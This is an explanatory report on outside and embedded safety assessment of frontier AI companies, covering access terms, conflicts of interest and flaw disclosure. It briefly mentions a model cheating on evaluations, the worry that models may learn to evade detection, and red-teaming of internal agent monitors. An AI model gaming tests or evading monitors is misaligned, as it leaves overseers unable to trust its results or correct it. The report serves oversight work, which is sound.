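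METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It did find it reassuring that the cheating was obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported other examples, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

A fall in recorded misbehaviour can mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more, because the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of sessions and the monitors catch half of them, so the company records misbehaviour in 1%. If the next model's recorded rate is 0.2%, it may misbehave in only 0.4% of sessions, with the monitors working as before, or it may still misbehave in 2%, with the monitors now catching one case in ten. To find out which, somebody has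 to test the monitors, for example by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many they catch. METR concluded that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because settling it requires deep access to internal systems.

### The narrower view

Developers have generally wanted outside assessment in fewer circumstances, and have kept the decision about when to allow it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the safety policies of three companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

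There is a reasonable case for having outsiders review a developer's tests instead of embedding a team in the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated the worst that criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI retrained the model to be dangerous, which took equipment and skills that few outsiders have. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. An embedded team would probably have added little, and would have cost much more.

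Embedding has other drawbacks. Assessors may leak information or come across evidence of wrongdoing that exposes the company to lawsuits. They also take up the time of staff, who may be the people trying to make the model safer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends vetting, supervised work, limits on what assessors can take away, and a waiting period before they join a competitor. It also suggests standard contracts and a member of staff to coordinate the visit.

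These are good reasons to base outsiders' access on the question they are investigating. They are weaker reasons to let the developer decide which questions outsiders may ask, since it may not know what it has overlooked.

OpenAI set out a broader position in September 2026, in a document that covers four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The document rests on two definitions. A *safety claim* is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, together with the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. For example, "Our monitor flags at least 95% of attempts by coding agents to reach the open internet" might qualify if the company also said which agents and what kinds of attempt, but "Our model is safe" would not. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the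 company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and states what risk remains.

OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, or partial knowledge of how a system works. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

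### The first visits

Early assessments were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that nobody at Anthropic had known about. Around the same time, METR was running a pilot assessment of the risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted.

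METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate exercise, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

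At Anthropic, a single visitor found faults that the company's own staff had missed. This is the best evidence for embedding outside assessors in AI companies, but it doesn't show how many faults remained.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

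Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI on the work planned with METR and Goodfire. He also quotes Apollo on what it may publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers the restrictions on talking to staff.

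| Term | Announced arrangements |
|---|---|
| Subject | **Apollo:** whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. **METR:** misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. **Transluce:** the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. **Goodfire:** monitoring and debugging training by examining the inside of models |
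| Duration | **Apollo:** four months. **METR:** a first phase on one training run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally. **Transluce:** six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Staff | **Apollo:** six people. **Transluce:** people whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved. **Goodfire:** interpretability researchers |
| Models and documents | **Apollo:** in the first stage, selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems. **METR:** samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run. **Transluce:** a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
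| Contact with employees | **Apollo:** pre-approved employees; if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Payment | **Transluce:** no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Redaction | **Apollo:** OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. **Transluce:** OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
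| Publication | **Apollo:** two public reports. **Transluce:** one public report, with no results from internal-only models. **Goodfire:** some findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Appeals | **Transluce:** first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which it may also approach directly |

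Some of these terms improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts. Under the extracts it published in November 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing, and anything they produced with an unreleased model was confidential. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post only for confidential material. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models. It can also state publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

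The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is harder to defend, because much of the argument for embedding concerns models that the public can't use. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and the released one does not, it can tell the board's committee but not the public. The committee's access to the unredacted findings has some value, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on them.

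Apollo's rule on conversations guards against publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but it could also keep important findings out of Apollo's reports, because it lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its employees know. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

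### Was the September promise kept?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said that assessors learn from interviews what they are missing. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Assessors who can talk only to approved employees and cannot read Slack have less access than a typical employee.

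The assessors say their access is limited. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

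Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and considers all four assessors good choices. But he thinks the pilots fall short of the promise Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI does not mention Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

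OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can seek an official statement about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

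It is sensible for a company to start small when it gives outsiders access to systems that thieves and competitors would like to see. There is also little experience of applying the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum has outlined for embedded work. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and by the assessors' own descriptions, the first phase doesn't provide it. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to.

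OpenAI has dismissed its technical contact for METR and two colleagues over disputed policy breaches, so formal permission to talk may not be enough either.

### What Anthropic promised and did

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

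Anthropic's terms are considerably broader than those of OpenAI's pilots. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

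Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Critics still see possible conflicts of interest, point to the record of the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look well supervised, since it was preparing to go public and featured its safety measures prominently in its presentation to investors.

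The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

### A worked case: AI that speeds up AI research

The most important assessment so far concerns how much Anthropic's models are helping to build their successors. If AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could become too fast for the people responsible for safety to keep up. Outsiders can see that a company is releasing models more quickly, but they can't easily tell why.

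METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used non-public evidence from Anthropic to estimate how much the company's research was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

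At that rate, improvement that used to take a year takes about six months. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define. The estimate doesn't mean AI does half of Anthropic's research.

The cause is harder to establish than the pace. Other things can speed up research too, including more staff and more computing power. If AI help had multiplied the pace by 1.6 and everything else by 1.25, together they would have doubled it:

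1.6 × 1.25 = 2.0

Those two factors are invented, but they show what an assessor has to separate. Doing so requires details of how the company trains its models and how much computing power it has. Anthropic says it can't publish such details because they are commercially sensitive.

That conflict limited what METR could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without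 revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. Still, readers have to take much of the argument on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. An outsider with the same material might have reached a different estimate.

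The assessment nevertheless gave the public a conclusion that Anthropic did not control. In a separate review in November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. NPR reported that METR's findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people were calling for new regulation.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing does not show that one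 led to the other.

### Access is not evidence

A company can announce that independent experts are working in its offices before those experts have found anything out. The announcement shows that the company is willing to accept some outside scrutiny, but not that its models are safe, or even that the experts will be able to determine whether they are.

Evaluators with inside access may also be unable to answer their question. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were inside OpenAI but still couldn't query the model. Working at OpenAI also wouldn't have prevented the cheating that made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

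Embedded work is especially hard to repeat. Anyone can rerun the charity's 120 conversations, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun METR's analysis. Even a second team with the same permissions might find that the systems had changed. Having two groups examine the same claim separately, ideally with different methods, would partly address this. OpenAI has mostly given its four assessors different subjects, which covers more ground but provides fewer checks on any one finding. Apollo's and METR's work on misbehaviour during training may overlap enough to allow some comparison.

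It would be wrong to conclude that access doesn't matter. Without it, the METR employee who visited Anthropic in March could not have found the faults in its monitoring, and nobody outside the company could have made an informed estimate of its acceleration. Access makes certain evidence possible. How much a reader should believe then depends on details that a good assessment will state:

- the exact claim the assessors tested, and what result would have counted against it;
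- the material they asked for and didn't get;
- whether they chose their own samples or the developer chose for them;
- which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends writing several of these into the contract. Assessors would get the same access as employees doing similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Their work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a six-week visit can miss a risk that appears after it ends. None of OpenAI's pilots goes that far. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement.

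It also asks developers to make one senior employee accountable for responding to the findings, and to publish which recommendations they will adopt and how. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government. Transluce's agreement provides for escalation to the board's committee but not to anyone outside OpenAI.

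## Keeping outside assessors independent

Suppose the vendor of the county's benefits chatbot admires the advice charity's test and offers to pay for the next one. Nobody asks the charity to change a result, but its staff now have a reason to hope the next test finds only minor problems.

The charity could lose its independence in other ways too. A foundation that supports it might own shares in the vendor. The caseworker who scores the conversations might be applying for a job with the vendor. The vendor might give the charity access to the chatbot's logs that it could later withdraw, or ask to approve the report before publication. These problems need separate remedies, because refusing the vendor's money would not resolve the caseworker's conflict of interest.

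Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down every potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and similar groups. An assessor can fail the test even if its staff are honest and its findings are correct, because outsiders often can't check either.

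### Money, donors and staff

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows developers to pay for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.

Donations are harder to judge. In 2025 Transluce received 38% of its revenue as unrestricted gifts from employees of two companies whose models it evaluates. Anthropic employees gave 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all from their personal holdings. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, but they don't show how many people donated. An evaluator has more reason to worry about upsetting its donors if it relies on only a few. A damaging report could also reduce the value of any shares the donors hold.

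METR tells donors on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes has described a looser rule, under which METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The donation page mentions METR's 2026 risk report, so the stricter rule is probably the current one.

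Neither rule covers investors who don't work for an AI company. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and treats AI as a major risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism.

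Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind a group that inspected oil companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that the structure damages public trust whatever the individuals intend.

The reply about charitable vehicles is only partly convincing. Donors who give their shares away can no longer get rich from them, but if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still depends on the company's value. The reply about former employees is more convincing, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at AI companies, and excluding them all would leave evaluators short of skills.

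The comparison with oil is also incomplete because donors who fear AI may be as likely to welcome an exaggerated warning as a reassuring result. Their influence could therefore distort findings in either direction.

### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that takes no money may still need a developer's permission to continue its work. The best evidence of how this affects an assessment comes from METR's account of the pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the pilot and some of its judgements.

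Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report. They did see a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

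METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that it couldn't defend is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers who want to know which company has the weakest safeguards. The companies' right to leave silently is worse still, because if those with the most to hide withdraw, the rest will make the industry look safer than it is, and readers won't know that anyone has left.

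Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

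METR's later conduct eases some of this concern, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in November while it had a team inside the company. An evaluator that was simply afraid of losing access would probably have kept quiet. Still, outsiders can't see which criticisms METR chose not to make, or know how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a product release.

### What AEF-1 requires

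The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has tried to set common rules for such cases. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 as a standard with a checklist, under the full title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers access and transparency as well as independence. Three of its requirements matter most here:

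- **Requirement 2.2:** the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Requirement 2.3:** the evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and follows it.
- **Requirement 2.4:** the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This includes any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also asks whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

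Requirement 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, while requirement 2.4 mostly requires disclosure. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so an evaluator could declare a serious conflict and still meet requirement 2.4.

Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. METR included one in its report on the early 2026 pilot. The Forum also counts Transluce's mental-health study and the principles of SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, as early uses of the standard.

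### The September 2026 letter

After several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how the arrangement should work, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, and Transluce now puts the number above 200. All of them signed in a personal capacity. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; and the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, two organisations that could be hired under these terms.

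The signatories set five conditions:

1. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant commercial business with it, and give it no reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and both discloses and mitigates its conflicts.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
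3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue after such a finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with relevant staff.

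The ban on ownership applies to all frontier AI companies, so it is wider than AEF-1's rule against control by the developer under evaluation. The letter is also stricter than AEF-1 about future funding. But it lets a developer choose and pay its evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI's first pilots don't meet the condition on access.

Anthropic has published a similar principle, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its chosen evaluators is Accenture, a large consulting firm. To judge whether Accenture meets the letter's first condition, readers would need to know how much other business the two companies do together.

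### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He reports no other reply from them. He responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

To illustrate them, he invents an evaluator called Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister and seeks investment from their father. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also fears losing future evaluations if he writes a critical report, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job.

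Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. However, requirement 2.4 obliges evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one. Andy should therefore declare the offer, but he could answer the specific prompts truthfully without mentioning it. Bak-Coleman's objections are stronger as criticism of the checklist than as claims about what AEF-1 permits.

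His first objection is that the employment question covers only people who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". It doesn't ask about earlier jobs, finished consulting work or pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October 2026 assessment of its research. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
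- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's views, and contributed to the company's safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental-health study, which tested GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him with work on its early 2026 report on OpenAI and three other companies. His recent employment does not appear in the report's checklist.

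The wording supports this objection, and the examples show that the gap affects real evaluations, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own assessment, so METR disclosed them even though the employment question did not require it to. Hewitt's case seems less troubling because he had advised OpenAI on a different subject and the study covered dozens of models, but readers should still have been able to weigh it. A four-year look-back would cover both men's past work, but the job talks need a separate question about future employment.

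The objection about competitors also describes the text correctly. Requirement 2.2 would not stop Anthropic from controlling a group that evaluates OpenAI, although the group would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held in it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing drug or device may discuss the recommendations it affects but may not vote on them.

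Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's first embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. The case is therefore a better example of a conflict of interest that needs disclosure than of control by a competitor. Unlike in most of the other conflicts, any bias would probably be against OpenAI, since Anthropic is a rival and has little reason to want OpenAI to look good. The September letter would forbid a frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator, but it doesn't say whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

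Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Andy's sister holds the shares he gave her and is also offering him a job. The general duty to disclose could cover both facts, but it relies on Andy to decide that they matter. METR's reasonable-person test would do better because it requires staff to write conflicts down before judging them. It would also cover the friendships and shared offices that worry Gyges. Banning every friendship would be unworkable in such a small field, but the person leading an assessment could at least have no close ties to the staff whose work it examines.

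The fourth objection, that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, is the hardest to fix by rewriting a checklist. Almost every evaluator would like to be invited back, so readers learn little when one declares that hope. METR's account of its pilot shows that the pressure is real. The signatories of the September letter want secure funding and protection from retaliation, but a developer can also let a contract lapse. Guaranteed access for several years would reduce the pressure, and so would having someone other than the developer choose the next evaluator.

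Finally, Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. None of the three requirements above mentions such stakes, though the general duty to disclose conflicts might cover a very large donor. Transluce's figures on gifts from AI company employees show that more disclosure is practical, but they don't cover outside investors, whose stakes may be much larger. Under a workable rule, each evaluator would name every donor who provides more than a set share of its income and publish what those donors say about their AI holdings.

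He also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all specific to AI, yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. The length is not a fault in itself, since the standard also covers other subjects. But medical journals have dealt with industry money for decades, and AEF-1 would be better if it had adopted their questions about past employment. The Forum can fairly reply that it called these conditions a minimum and that its members may do more.

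### Who chooses, who pays and who can disqualify

Better disclosure would still leave developers in charge of which assessors they invite. Several proposals would take some of that power away from them.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. A developer that disliked an auditor's findings could not pick a friendlier one next time, and auditors would no longer depend on developers for future access.

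The scheme's weakness is that it is opt-in, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or the law give it a reason to join. The government might also interfere. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves say that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. If officials controlled publication as well as assignment, reports could go unpublished, as the CAMLIS report did.

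Brundage and colleagues put more emphasis on disciplining auditors. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The cooling-off periods would close much of the gap Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's question about employment. Some of them work for METR, Transluce and Apollo, so they are asking for supervision of their own employers.

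An oversight board can punish an auditor that hides a serious fault, but it does less to help an honest auditor whose client quietly declines to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, an auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the whole organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels describe confidence in an auditor's conclusion, not the auditor's independence, so an auditor with no ties to a company may still have seen too little to provide a high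 level of assurance.

The European Union is working on a way to score evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, its AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and in October published a report on the discussion. The scores would cover qualifications and independence, including whether an evaluator is free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants responded positively but raised concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change. Scores could show degrees of dependence that a yes-or-no checklist misses. Their effect will depend on whether the AI Office gives less weight to evaluations from evaluators with low scores when it decides whether a developer has complied with the AI Act.

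| Approach | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can disqualify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and evaluators' own policies | The developer, if the work needs private access | Donors or the developer, with disclosure | Nobody with legal power |
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, if it can withdraw accreditation |
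| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, with limits on shopping around | Usually the developer, until better models exist | The oversight body |
| EU scoring | The developer | Left open; financial ties affect the score | Nobody directly, though the AI Office could discount its work |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes as its model the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which grew out of checks on steam boilers. It argues for building similar trusted institutions before AI causes its first disaster.

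Commercial assessors also want a say in the rules. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House Accord. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if accreditation becomes compulsory.

### Whose risks an independent assessor examines

Even a fully independent assessor can examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. The warning comes from inside the field, since the centre belongs to the Forum and Miranda Bogen, who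 co-wrote the article, signed the September letter.

With the county's chatbot, for example, an accredited auditor might examine the company that built the underlying model, check its defences against hackers and people trying to build weapons, and issue a favourable report. The vendor could then quote that report in its next bid for a county contract, even though nobody had tested whether the chatbot gives Spanish speakers correct answers about food benefits.

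Brundage and colleagues include more ordinary harms, such as false medical information, addiction and self-harm, but their scheme covers frontier developers, and the vendor only rents a model from one. The EU's scoring is for evaluators of systemic risks. Neither would replace the charity's test. If a law treated a frontier audit as proof that every product built on the model was safe, the charity's clients would be worse off.

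### Questions to ask of an assessment

Independence matters most when nobody else can check the work, as with most embedded assessments. A worrying answer to one of these questions is a good reason to seek confirmation from someone without the same conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove the finding wrong.

1. Who chose the assessor, and did the developer reject any others?
2. What did the developer provide, including fees, computing credits and free access to models?
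3. What share of the assessor's income comes from the developer, its employees or its investors? Do any large donors hold stakes in a competitor?
4. In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a competitor, or advised either? Has anyone discussed a future job with them?
5. Do team members have relatives, partners or close friends whose work or wealth depends on the result?
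6. What did each person with a conflict do on the assessment, and did someone without one check that work?
7. Can the developer end the assessor's access whenever it likes?
8. Could a company have withdrawn before publication without readers finding out?
9. Who could remove material from the report, and on what grounds? Did the assessor leave out any criticism to protect the relationship?
10. Who, apart from the assessor, checked these answers, and what happens if one is false?
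11. Which groups of users did the assessor leave out, and who made that decision?

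## Reporting a flaw and deciding when to publish

The advice charity has 120 scored conversations in which the county's chatbot refused eligible people more often in Spanish than in English. Nobody who runs the chatbot has seen them. The charity must decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and how long to wait before telling the public.

The county, the vendor, the AI company that supplies the underlying model and a state agency all have some control over the chatbot. The state agency writes the eligibility guidance that the chatbot uses and supervises the benefits offices in every county. Any of the four might have caused the problem, and the charity can't tell from outside which one did.

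### Classifying the flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, a finder keeps a flaw secret at first because an attacker could use the details before people have installed a patch. The charity's finding is different because there is no attacker to keep it from, there may be no single fault to patch, and more people lose benefits while the charity stays quiet.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that machine learning needs its own disclosure process for reasons like these. Longpre and colleagues add technical reasons in their FLARE-AI paper. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users can't see which version they are using, so a tester may be unable to reproduce a problem after the developer changes something. A model's behaviour is also probabilistic, which makes it hard to say exactly when someone has exploited it. But central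 hosting also lets the developer repair the product for everyone at once.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, offers a usable test. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable;
- malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term;
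- a specific and feasible technical fix exists.

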